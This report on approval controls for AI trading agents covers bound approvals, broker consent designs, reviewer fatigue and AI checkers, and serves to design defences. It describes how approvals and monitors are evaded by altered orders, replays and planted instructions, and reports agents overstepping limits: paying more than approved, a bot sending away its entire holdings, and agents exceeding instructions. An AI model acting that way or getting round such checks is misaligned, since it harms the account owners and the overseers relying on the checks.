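Retail brokers also ask for approvals, but usually from the only person involved. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* counted at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors that connected AI agents to live accounts between January and June 2026. When customers approve a trade their own agent proposes, they consent to the use of their money. Their approval is a check on the agent, but no second person reviews their decision.

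Robinhood, an American broker, has changed its approach to consent within a few months. When it opened to customers' own agents in May, it said customers could opt into manual approval (Robinhood, 2026). It was still rolling out approvals for these outside agents in July, according to Finder. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools for simulating and placing an order, but doesn't state that an agent must simulate an order before placing it.

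In late September the company announced that Robinhood Agents, which customers create inside its own app, was coming soon. Customers can require their approval for each trade. According to Robinhood (2026), this setting appears during setup and is on by default, but customers can change it at any time. The announcement also said the existing service had over 150,000 customers and almost 30 million tool calls a day, or about 200 per customer. Most of these are presumably requests for prices and account data, so a person could approve the orders but not every call.

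Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its accounts to outside agents in August. According to its *Agentic Investing*, customers approve orders in the bank's app before the bank executes them, which puts the approval outside the agent's own application. The bank requires two-factor authentication when the customer connects the agent and at regular intervals afterwards, but not for every order (Scalable Capital, 2026). Each trade also comes with cost information or a key information document that requires explicit confirmation. The announcement doesn't specify whether the customer or the agent sends that confirmation.

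Other companies ask customers to approve different things. Finder compared the disclosures of five American platforms and found that customers of the broker Public approve each agent before it goes live, while Coinbase Advisor needs approval before every action.

| Product | What the customer approves |
|---|---|
| Robinhood, with an outside agent | The connection, and trades if the customer wants to confirm them |
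| Robinhood Agents | Each trade, unless the customer switches this off |
| Scalable Capital | Each order, in the bank's app |
| Public | Each agent, before it starts |
| Coinbase Advisor | Each action |

Labels for these products can mislead. PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* describes the AI at Interactive Brokers as advisory only. That fits the tab where customers submit drafts themselves, but the broker's Irish site also lists prompts for "Autonomous Trading", such as closing any stock position that falls 15% below its cost.

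Agreeing to run an agent is much weaker consent than approving each trade. Finder describes Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot that an OpenAI employee built in February with $50,000 and instructions to "make no mistakes". Within three days it sent a stranger its entire holdings instead of a small tip. The holdings were worth about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account. Its builder had chosen to run the bot but had not approved that transfer. A prompt showing the amount would have given him a chance to stop it.

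Lawmakers and regulators have begun to ask who should answer for an agent's trades. All five platforms in Finder's comparison place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood tells its customers that all investment decisions are theirs, even when an agent places the orders. On that view the customer is the maker, so a customer who taps "Approve" is approving their own trade. Stripe instead views the agent as an independent actor, but under either view one person instructs the agent and approves the result.

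When people trade with their own money, their consent may be enough. They can't defraud themselves, and the broker usually has no duty to find someone to challenge a bad purchase. Coinbase Advisor comes closer to being a real second party, because Finder reports that Coinbase Advisor is registered as an investment adviser. When it recommends a trade the customer didn't ask for, the proposal and the approval come from parties with different interests.

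A one-person firm that manages other people's money differs from Farah's shop. Suppose Ana leaves to run a small fund alone, with an agent to prepare her trades. Under Stripe's definition, she could approve every order and the log would show two actors, but her investors would have no protection against her mistakes or dishonesty. She could pay an outside firm, such as the company that keeps the fund's accounts, to act as checker for orders above $5 million. If that is too slow or expensive, she can ask her broker to block orders above that size. If she does neither, she should describe her approval to investors as a confirmation step, not separation of duties.

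## What exactly an approval covers

The server can now hold Ana's order until someone other than its makers approves it, but the order record stores that approval only as a name and a status. Suppose Ben approves the sale of 200,000 shares at 10:00, the status changes to READY, and at 10:01 Carl changes the quantity to 250,000. The status is still READY, so the release service sends the larger order. Some agents in the Bank-World tests likewise paid more than their manager had approved. A bound approval prevents this because it is valid only for one exact order, for a limited time and for one use.

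### Building a bound approval

The server starts by writing the order in one standard form. Otherwise two programs could write the same order differently, for example with the price as 42 in one and 42.00 in the other. RFC 8785, a published format, fixes the sequence of the fields, the spacing and the way numbers look. Ana's order would become one line of text, broken here to fit the page:

```
{"account":"FUND-A","currency":"USD","limit_price":"42.00",
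"order_id":"A-1001","order_type":"limit","quantity":200000,
"side":"sell","symbol":"XYZ","time_in_force":"day"}
```

The text has to include every field that affects the trade. The "time_in_force" field sets how long the order stays open at the exchange, and "day" means the exchange cancels it at the close. If the firm left this field out, someone could change a one-day order to stay open for weeks, and Ben's approval would still match.

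The server then computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the text. The usual function, SHA-256, turns text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing a single digit gives a different one. The digest doesn't prove who approved the order, because anyone who has the order can compute it, so the server has to store the approval where only the order service can write.

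Writing the same number in a different format changes the digest. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examines an approval tool from Microsoft that writes decimal numbers in Python's format instead of the standard one. Three of the paper's five sample numbers would give a different digest in a program written in another language. This fault is fairly safe, because the server refuses a good order instead of accepting a changed one, but traders won't tolerate it for long. Ana's firm can avoid it by storing prices as text with a fixed number of decimals.

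When Ben clicks "Approve", the server stores this record:

```
digest       the digest of the text above
approver     ben
approval_id  a number the server never issues twice
approved_at  10:00
expires_at   10:15
used_at      (empty)
```

The server has to build Ben's screen from the same stored order that it uses for the digest, so that the order he reads is the one he approves.

For an order above $5 million, the release service then repeats the calculation:

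```
release(order number):
    in one indivisible step:
        compute the digest of the order as it is now stored
        refuse unless an approval exists with
            the same digest
            an approver who is not one of the order's makers
            expires_at later than now
            used_at still empty
        set used_at = now and status = SENDING
    run the pre-trade controls; stop if one blocks the order
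    send the order to the broker
```

Carl's change to 250,000 shares produces a new digest that matches no approval, so the order stays where it is.

A server can also skip the comparison by running a stored copy of the request. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system that saves a snapshot of the agent's request, waits for approval, and then runs the snapshot. Apache Fineract also runs a stored copy. The stored copy is enough if nobody can edit it and the program that runs it reads it directly. The digest is useful when an order passes through several programs or when people can edit it while it waits. Kodathala and colleagues use both methods. Their gateway runs the stored copy and returns an error if the agent resubmits the request with different details.

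### One use, even when something fails

The "used_at" field stops an agent that resends its request from selling the shares twice. A dropped connection is harder to handle, because if the release service loses contact after sending the order but before the broker replies, it can't tell whether the broker has the order. *Agenra* (2026), a proposed language for writing agents' permissions, treats an approval for one exact call as used even if the call fails. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) is similarly cautious in its example of a fictional bank. If a payment times out after the bank has committed it, the bank must check its records and never send a second payment.

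Before anyone at Ana's firm resends order A-1001, somebody has to ask the broker whether it received the order. If it didn't, Ben has to approve the sale a second time. These steps are a nuisance, but skipping them could result in the firm selling 400,000 shares.

The record of use also has to survive a restart. Kodathala and colleagues tested toolkits for building agents. In five of them, one approval worked twice if the testers returned the agent's run to an earlier saved state, because the approval had no single-use number or expiry of its own. An OMS has the same weakness if the firm restores it from a backup. If Ben's approval was used at 10:03 and the backup dates from 10:02, the approval looks unused. After a restore, the firm should cancel every open approval and compare its orders with the broker's.

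### Six changes to Ben's order

Ben has approved the sale of 200,000 shares at $42.00 or better.

| What happens after he approves | Does his approval still hold? |
|---|---|
| The quantity rises to 250,000 | No |
| The quantity falls to 150,000 | No |
| The limit drops to $41.50 | No |
| The account changes to another fund's | No |
| The agent splits the order into 40 orders of 5,000 | No, because none of the 40 matches |
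| The market moves | Yes, until the approval expires |

Ben's approval clearly doesn't cover the larger quantity or the new account. He never agreed to sell the extra 50,000 shares, worth $2.1 million at the limit price. A sale from another fund's account would have the same size and price but affect different investors.

A firm could decide to allow the smaller quantity, but if the fund needs $8.4 million to pay departing investors, selling only 150,000 shares may leave it $2.1 million short. Ben's approval does cover a partly completed order, such as when buyers take only 150,000 of the 200,000 shares at $42.00, because nobody has changed the order. If Ana cuts the order to 100,000 shares, it is worth $4.2 million and needs no approval under the house rule.

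Lowering the limit to $41.50 reduces the minimum proceeds by $100,000. It also reduces the order's notional value from $8.4 million to $8.3 million, so a check only for increases in size would miss the change. Raising the limit also invalidates the approval because, although the fund can't receive a worse price, it may sell nothing.

### Forty orders under one approval

Traders often have good reason to split an order, because offering 200,000 shares at once can push the price down. If the broker's algorithm does the splitting, the OMS still sends one order and Ben's approval covers it. The firm should then add the choice of algorithm and its settings to the standard form, because they can determine whether the shares are sold over ten minutes or six hours.

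If the agent splits the order before it reaches the broker, each of the 40 orders is worth $210,000. A server that looks at them one at a time would release them all without any approval, which is also how a dishonest maker could stay below the threshold. The server therefore has to connect them to the order that Ben approved, called the parent order. It checks that each part has the same share, side and account and a limit of at least $42.00, and it keeps a running total:

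```
UPDATE approvals
SET    released = released + :quantity
WHERE  approval_id = :approval
AND    released + :quantity <= 200000
AND    expires_at > :now
```

Suppose the server has released 195,000 shares and two orders for 5,000 each arrive together. Because the test and the update are again a single instruction, only one order succeeds and the fund can't sell 205,000. *Provable Compliance* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design paper from the software company ChainIT, calls this step a reservation and places it before the system issues permission to pay.

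If Ana cancels an order for 5,000 shares after 2,000 have sold, the server can return the remaining 3,000 to the total only after the broker confirms the cancellation, because they may still sell until then.

### Why an order's approval should expire within minutes

Stripe's 14 days suit a refund because $900 owed to a customer this week is still $900 next week. The value of a share order changes while it waits. Suppose XYZ's price typically moves by 2% in a trading day of six and a half hours. If price moves at different times are independent of one another, the typical move grows with the square root of time:

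| Time between approval and release | Typical price move | On $8.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2% ÷ √26 = 0.39% | $33,000 |
| 1 trading day | 2% | $168,000 |
| 14 days (10 trading days) | 2% × √10 = 6.3% | $531,000 |

Ana's limit prevents a sale below $42.00, but it doesn't fully protect the fund if the price rises before release. If the price reaches $44.00, the broker starts selling near that price, but there may not be enough buyers there for all 200,000 shares, and the rest could sell for closer to $42.00. The fund could receive up to $400,000 less than the shares were worth when the order went out. Ben's approval would still match because the digest doesn't include the market price.

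A short expiry reduces this risk. The server can also store the market price at the time of approval and refuse to release the order if the price has since moved by more than, say, 2%. Proposals should expire as well. Otherwise, if Ana proposes the sale at 9:30 and Ben approves it at 11:00, a 15-minute approval window starts when Ana's reasons are already 90 minutes old.

Forty orders spread over a day need an approval that lasts all day. The firm accepts more market risk by selling gradually, so the price check matters more for these orders than for one sent immediately.

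### The Authority–Inference Separation study

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) describes a prototype with bound approvals, tested at University College London. Its principle is that an agent's reasoning should not give it the power to carry out a transaction. The agent fills in a "financial action intent", a form with separate fields for the action, asset, amount, recipient and route (such as a bank or a blockchain). The form also identifies the agent, the person responsible for it, and the applicable version of the firm's policy.

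A separate component, which contains no language model, checks the form against fixed rules. It tests whether the amount is within the limit, for example, and whether any required human approval exists. It then returns a refusal or a signed token, with a reason code in either case. The agent can attach an explanation, but the explanation has no effect on the decision. The program that carries out the transaction checks the token again:

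```
Execute(I, t) = 1  ⇔  Verify(τ) = 1
                      ∧ Bind(τ, h(I)) = 1
                      ∧ t < t_exp
                      ∧ Unused(n) = 1
```

Here I is the intent, h(I) its digest, t the current time, τ the token, t_exp its expiry and n its single-use number. The symbol ∧ means "and". The transaction goes ahead only if the token is genuine, belongs to this exact intent, has not expired and is unused. Gong and colleagues want tokens to be short-lived but don't set a length, so each firm has to choose one for its own markets.

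They compared this design with two simpler ones. In one, the agent could reach the execution program directly. In the other, the software that runs the agent checked each transaction first, but nothing tied the result of that check to what was later executed. All three were tested on the same 48 cases, 12 in each of four areas: treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Each set of 12 had two legitimate transactions, nine attacks, and one purchase in which the payment succeeded but the service was never delivered.

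| Attack | Accepted with direct access | Accepted with checks in the agent's software | Accepted by the full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive amount, forbidden asset, expired mandate or missing approval | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Outdated policy or planted instruction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Recipient or route changed after the check | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Second use of an authorisation | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
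| Total | 36 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

All three designs accepted the eight legitimate transactions. In the four cases where the service was never delivered, the simpler designs marked the job as complete, while the full design kept it open for someone to resolve.

The middle column shows what a check can miss if it runs before the transaction and isn't tied to it afterward. Twelve of the 20 failures were changes or repeats that came after the check. Ben's approval of 200,000 shares has the same weakness if the server stores only the status READY.

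The percentages have little meaning outside the study. The tests used no live model, and the researchers wrote both the designs and the attacks. A design without single-use numbers can't block a repeated transaction, so its result was certain before the test. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they expected rates of exactly zero or one in such cases. Each type of attack had the same outcome in all four areas, so the 36 attacks amount to nine yes-or-no findings. The tests left out stolen keys, collusion and simultaneous requests. No attack split an order or had a maker approve their own transaction, so the study supports binding but gives no evidence about separation of duties.

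Tests on released software suggest that the weakness is real. Kodathala and colleagues measured binding in eight approval mechanisms from toolkits for building agents. Three ran only the approved action. One resisted changes sent through its normal interface, but not changes to its stored data. The other four could run something other than the approved action. These tests also used a stand-in for the model, and they covered each toolkit's default behavior, so a careful developer could add the missing check.

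### Dynamic linking in European payments

European law already requires a kind of bound approval for remote electronic payments. The rule on dynamic linking requires the code that authenticates a payment to be specific to its amount and payee. Kodathala and colleagues add that the payer must see both while authenticating, and that changing either one invalidates the code. If a customer approves €900 to a plumber, a thief who intercepts the code can't use it to send €900 to himself.

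An approval for Ana's order needs to cover more than the amount and the broker, because someone could keep both the same and sell shares in a different company. Even for payments, an approval at the fictional bank described by Cuneo and colleagues covers the account, currency, execution date and period of validity as well as the amount and payee. They haven't tested this design.

With dynamic linking, the payer approves their own payment, so no second person is involved. The rule applies to payments, not share orders, so it doesn't bind Ana's firm when it sells stock, though the firm can still borrow the idea.

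The rule's general requirement is currently in the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which each EU country puts into national law, and its technical details are in Commission Regulation 2018/389. A replacement was close to adoption in November 2026. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament's economic committee had approved the new Payment Services Regulation by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament was due to vote on 14 December. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council had adopted its position on 29 October and that the texts still needed Parliament's approval.

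Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, which The Paypers expects to be between November 2028 and January 2029. Freshfields lists customer authentication among the subjects that move into the regulation, so those rules will apply directly in every EU country without national laws. The technical details may move too. Scott McInnes of the law firm Bird & Bird told Ifrim (2026), in *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR*, that the package brings some requirements from technical rules and guidance into the legislation itself. Until the change takes effect, PSD2 and the 2018 regulation still apply.

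### Exact approvals in a moving market

When the market moves, Ana needs a new approval from Ben only if she wants a new limit, because a price move doesn't change her order. The main practical objection to exact binding, that she has to go back to Ben after every move, is therefore overstated. But if the price falls to $41.70 and she asks to lower her limit to match, the price may be $41.50 by the time Ben answers, and on a bad day this could keep happening all afternoon.

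The firm can let Ben approve a range instead, known as a tolerance band:

```
side         sell
symbol       XYZ
account      FUND-A
quantity     at most 200,000 in total
limit_price  at least 41.50
orders       at most 40
expires_at   16:00
```

The digest then covers this record, so nobody can widen the band without invalidating the approval. The server checks each order against the record and subtracts the order's quantity from the total.

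Kodathala and colleagues built something similar, which they call a grant. A user who approves one action can also allow similar ones, with a maximum amount, a maximum number of uses and an expiry. The amount can vary up to the maximum, but the recipient and account must stay the same. For Ana's order, the share, side and account should likewise stay fixed.

A band gives the agent some of Ben's discretion, so he has to judge the worst order it permits. Here the worst order is 200,000 shares at $41.50, and the record doesn't require the agent to try $42.00 first. A band that follows the market, such as "at most 1% below the current price", is riskier in a falling market. It allows $41.58 when the price is $42.00 and $37.62 when the price is $38.00, so it also needs a fixed minimum price.

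The band's width depends on how much the share price moves. With the 2% daily figure used above, a typical 15-minute move is about 16 cents. A 10-cent band would often send Ana back to Ben, while a 50-cent band would rarely do so in a calm market.

Bands also make a careless approval more harmful. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attacker who tries to extend an earlier approval to a new recipient. Against an approver who read the main fields but sometimes missed a change, the attack succeeded in 20% of trials when each action needed its own approval, and in none with a grant, because a grant can't extend to a new recipient. A second approver approved without reading 30% of the time. The attack then succeeded in 30% of trials without grants and 70% with them, because one careless click also approved the grant's later uses.

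These approvers were programs with assumed error rates, and each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. Ana's firm could require Ben to type the lowest acceptable price and the total quantity himself whenever he approves a band. That would take him a few seconds, and he would at least have to consider the worst order he was allowing.

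## Whether the checker really checks

With a bound approval, the server can show that Ben approved Ana's exact order before it went out, but not that he read it. The server stores the same record whether he clicks without looking or questions Ana for ten minutes first. For his approval to be worth something, Ben has to see what the order will do, have time to think about it, and judge it for himself. At Citibank and at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, several people approved a transfer that none of them intended.

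### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

In August 2020 Citibank, which was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Instead it paid off the whole loan, about $894 million, three years early and largely with its own money (East & Partners, *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal*, 2022).

Citibank's procedure required one person to enter the payment, a second to check it, and a senior manager to approve it. Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 decision, after a trial in New York, describes how all three missed the error. The bank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to make this interest payment alone. Staff had to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, then direct the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank. The instructions were to set three fields to that account. The first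 employee set only one, and the other two also believed that one was enough. Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not give the amount.

The bank had separated the duties properly, and a server that compared names would have found three different people. But all three had the same wrong belief about the software, and a fourth approver with the same training would probably have shared it. The warning didn't help because the interest was also due to leave the bank, so the message applied to both the correct payment and the wrong one.

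A single line on the approval screen could have helped all three: "Leaving the bank: $894 million. Interest due: $7.8 million." Anyone can see that the first amount is more than a hundred times the second, even without understanding Flexcube's fields.

Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court reversed his decision in September 2022, and Citibank settled with all ten that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. The bank spent more than two years trying to recover money that a clear total might have stopped it from sending.

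### What Bybit's signers saw

Citibank's approvers misunderstood an accurate screen, whereas Bybit's were shown a false one. On 21 February 2025, the exchange made what should have been a routine transfer from offline storage to a wallet connected to the internet. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that such transfers needed signatures from several employees, and *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that at least three signed. Attackers had altered what appeared on their screens, so the employees approved a different transaction from the one displayed, and Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion.

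The Bybit signers could also have checked the transaction on a separate hardware device, but they signed without verifying the full details on it, according to an expert in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* concluded that signers should check the transaction's raw data as well as the display. This works only if they can read the data, and most people can't check a transaction that a device shows as a long string of characters.

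Ana's firm could give Ben an independent display of each large order by sending it to an app on his phone. A separate program would read the stock, side, quantity, limit and account from the order record, and Ben would compare them with his computer screen before approving. If someone had altered the approval page to show 20,000 shares instead of 200,000, Ben would see the correct quantity on his phone. The two displays have to use different code, because an attacker who altered any code they shared could change both.

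The phone would not have prevented Citibank's mistake, because it would have accurately repeated the same confusing fields and misled the same people. Checking it also takes Ben a few seconds per order, and he may stop comparing after several months of perfect matches. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, a second device added no measurable protection beyond a trustworthy display on the first machine. The phone is most useful for very large orders, where the firm worries that someone may have tampered with the first machine.

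### What Ben's screen should show

Many approval prompts for AI agents give the user little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes prompts that read "Allow this action?" with no context, which leaves the user guessing. It found that most products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 user reports, counted 31 in which the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. In 80 reports, the users had let the agent act without asking for approval.

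The effect of the order "Sell 200,000 XYZ at $42.00" depends on what the fund owns. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. Suppose the fund holds 500,000 XYZ shares and another trader already has an open order to sell 350,000. Ana's order looks fine by itself, but together the two orders would sell 50,000 shares that the fund doesn't have. Ben, the approver, can see this only if his screen includes the other order.

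With no other order open, and assuming a $300 million fund with $2 million in cash, Ben's screen could look like this:

```
ORDER A-1001                       source: order record
Sell 200,000 XYZ at $42.00 or better, today only
Account FUND-A        Value at limit: $8,400,000
Makers: Ana (through trading-agent-7); Dana (agent's owner)

EFFECT IF FULLY SOLD               source: calculated by server
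                       Before          After
XYZ shares            500,000        300,000
Share of fund            7.0%           4.2%
Cash               $2,000,000    $10,400,000
Other open XYZ orders: none

AGENT'S EXPLANATION                source: agent, not checked
Investors are withdrawing $8.4 million on Friday.
```

The top part comes from the stored order, so the agent can't describe a different trade there. The server calculates the middle part from the fund's records, using the limit price and ignoring fees. If the price or holding is missing, the server should show "unknown" instead of a substitute such as the −1 that misled Citigroup's trader.

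The last part needs its label because the agent may be wrong about the withdrawal, and a well-written reason can make a bad order look sensible. If Ana wrote the reason herself, the screen should show her name so that Ben can hold her accountable for it.

Kodathala and colleagues tested whether the source of the description matters, using 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent wrote the description and 98% when trusted code built it from the action's fields. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the result supports the design of the screen but doesn't show how much better Ben would do.

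### Four hundred proposals a day

A good screen takes time to read. Suppose Ben needs two minutes for each order and the firm's agents propose 400 a day that need approval:

```
400 × 2 minutes = 800 minutes = 13.3 hours
7 hours ÷ 2 minutes = 210 orders
```

If Ben does nothing else for seven hours, he can review 210 of the 400 orders. To get through them all, he would have to decide one every 63 seconds without a break. A second checker would raise capacity to 420 orders, which is barely enough.

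Even 200 orders a day is too many for Ben alone, although it is below his limit of 210. Orders don't arrive at even intervals, and some take longer than others, so a queue forms behind the difficult ones. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and varying review times, the average wait for a decision, including the review itself, is:

```
average wait = 1 ÷ (reviews per minute − proposals per minute)
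```

At 180 proposals in a 420-minute day, this is 1 ÷ (0.5 − 0.429), or 14 minutes.

| Proposals a day | Share of Ben's time used | Average wait | Orders that wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 50% | 4 minutes | 2% |
| 150 | 71% | 7 minutes | 12% |
| 180 | 86% | 14 minutes | 34% |
| 200 | 95% | 42 minutes | 70% |
| 400 | 190% | Keeps growing | Nearly all, once the queue builds up |

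These are long-run averages, so a day that starts with an empty queue would go somewhat better than the fourth row shows. If the firm lets proposals expire after 15 minutes, as it should in a moving market, Ben can handle perhaps 150 a day before expired orders become a regular nuisance. Beyond that, traders will complain and Ben will be tempted to read less of each proposal. The server would not stop him, and the shorter queue would make the process look much healthier.

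### What people do when agents ask for approval

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly. Studies from 2026, mostly of programming, give some idea of how strong it is with AI agents.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were willing to refuse when the question seemed worth their attention.

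To measure attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Ben would probably do better than the testers, who had no stake in the code, may have assumed that a test environment was harmless, and hadn't taken on the job of second approver. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because the article announces a product that replaces most of the prompts. But the people who had answered the most prompts did worst, and that fall from 17% to 5% matters to any firm that plans to put hundreds of orders in front of one person.

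*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 reviewers whose situation is closer to Ben's, because they review work on real projects. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews of code by AI agents over about seven months. Approvals rose from 27.9% of the first tenth of each reviewer's reviews to 42.4% of the last tenth, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% over the same span.

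The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly and don't claim to have established a cause. Habit is a plausible part of the explanation, because approvals rose more with each reviewer's experience than with calendar time, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. Reviewers whose approval rate rose also tended to write fewer comments.

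People outside the software industry approved too much as well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the ones the task required and 40% of the excessive ones, so they could tell the difference, but not reliably.

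Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them. The comparison is rough, since each participant's rules determined which actions they saw, and Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group. Still, sending Ben fewer orders may not be enough to make him careful. Participants in every group also felt well in control, so asking Ben won't establish whether he checks properly.

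In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described watching agents more or less closely depending on the risk, their trust in the tool and time pressure. The paper cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. A firm that sees Ben approve the same kind of order 50 times shouldn't treat that as permission to stop asking him.

### Testing Ben

A firm can partly measure whether its reviewers really check proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the firm's policy states. The evidence it lists includes how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, whether the screen shows the consequences, and how well reviewers did on a sample of past decisions.

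If Ben approves most orders three seconds after opening them, he isn't reading them, but a longer delay doesn't prove that he is. In Yu and colleagues' study, code reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as they gained experience, while they commented less. The work was probably sitting in their queues. A low rejection rate doesn't prove that Ben isn't checking, either. If 1 order in 1,000 is wrong and he sees 100 a day, a perfect checker would approve 99.9% of them and reject about one every ten working days.

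Planting errors is a clearer test of whether Ben checks. The firm occasionally sends him an order with a deliberate mistake, such as a sale from the wrong fund, and records whether he rejects it. The release service must refuse every planted order, even if Ben approves it, and his screen must not reveal which orders are tests. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto baggage screeners' monitors. A modest number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If Ben catches 27 of 30 planted errors, his true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. Thirty tests are still enough to show that a checker who catches only four isn't checking.

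The mistakes have to vary. If every planted order has a misplaced decimal point, Ben will learn to look for decimal points.

### Can a second AI agent be the checker?

Given these results, a firm may wonder whether software would do the job better. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes a preview feature, announced in September 2026, that lets its AI reviewer approve changes to a software project. By default, the reviewer only assesses whether a change is ready. If an administrator turns approvals on, its approvals count toward the number the project requires. Administrators can limit the AI's approvals to certain files, and a new change to the code cancels its approval, as it would a person's.

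GitHub already doesn't count the approval of whoever asked Copilot for a change, but the announcement doesn't specify whether the AI reviewer can approve changes that Copilot wrote. If it can, a developer on a project that requires one approval could ask Copilot for a change and merge it without another person reviewing it. A team should test this before it turns the setting on.

AWS's *Preparing for agentic AI* advises financial firms to ensure that critical actions have supervision, "agentic or human". It also recommends maker-checker verification and separate duties for agents, but doesn't address whether the maker and the checker may both be agents.

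One argument for an AI checker is speed. If it takes ten seconds per order, it can review all 400 proposals in 67 minutes of computing time, and it can start on each one as soon as it arrives, so no order has to skip review because of a long queue. It also doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its block rate stayed flat however long the session had run.

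That figure comes from commands the researchers chose to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier article, reports a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. An AI checker at Ana's firm could make the same mistake, for example by treating "reduce the holding" as consent to sell all of it. The article describes the check as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

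An AI checker can also fail if it shares its sources with the trading agent, because a wrong report or a malicious instruction hidden in a document can mislead both. Anthropic keeps its coding agent's explanations away from the automated check so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Ana's firm can do the same by giving its checker only the order record and data from a separate source.

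The two agents also need different operators, so the firm could put the checking agent under the risk department and deny Dana access to its instructions. But then no person would have looked at the order. When a sale goes wrong, the firm can ask Ben what he saw and why he agreed, and he knows when he approves an order that he may be asked. An agent can generate an explanation afterwards, but it has no job or reputation to lose. Someone in the risk department would have to answer for approvals they never saw, and might reasonably refuse.

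### Language models often make the same mistakes

Using a different company's model for the checker makes it less independent than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

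Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. Each grader marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answer, so it overrated models weaker than itself. A checking agent that shares a misunderstanding with the trading agent would likewise approve the resulting trade.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

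Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of models contains. The nine models came from seven developers and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli measured how closely each pair's errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was 0.391, which a standard formula turns into a number of independent votes:

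```
9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2
```

Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. People share errors too, but Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators on the same material was 5.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the wording of the instructions didn't remove the shared errors.

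The effect on trades depends on how closely the two models' errors coincide there, which none of these studies measured. As an illustration, suppose two AI checkers each miss 10 of 100 wrong orders. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same order once. If their misses coincide as closely as those of Kohli's models, the number is:

```
100 × (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.391 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 4.5
```

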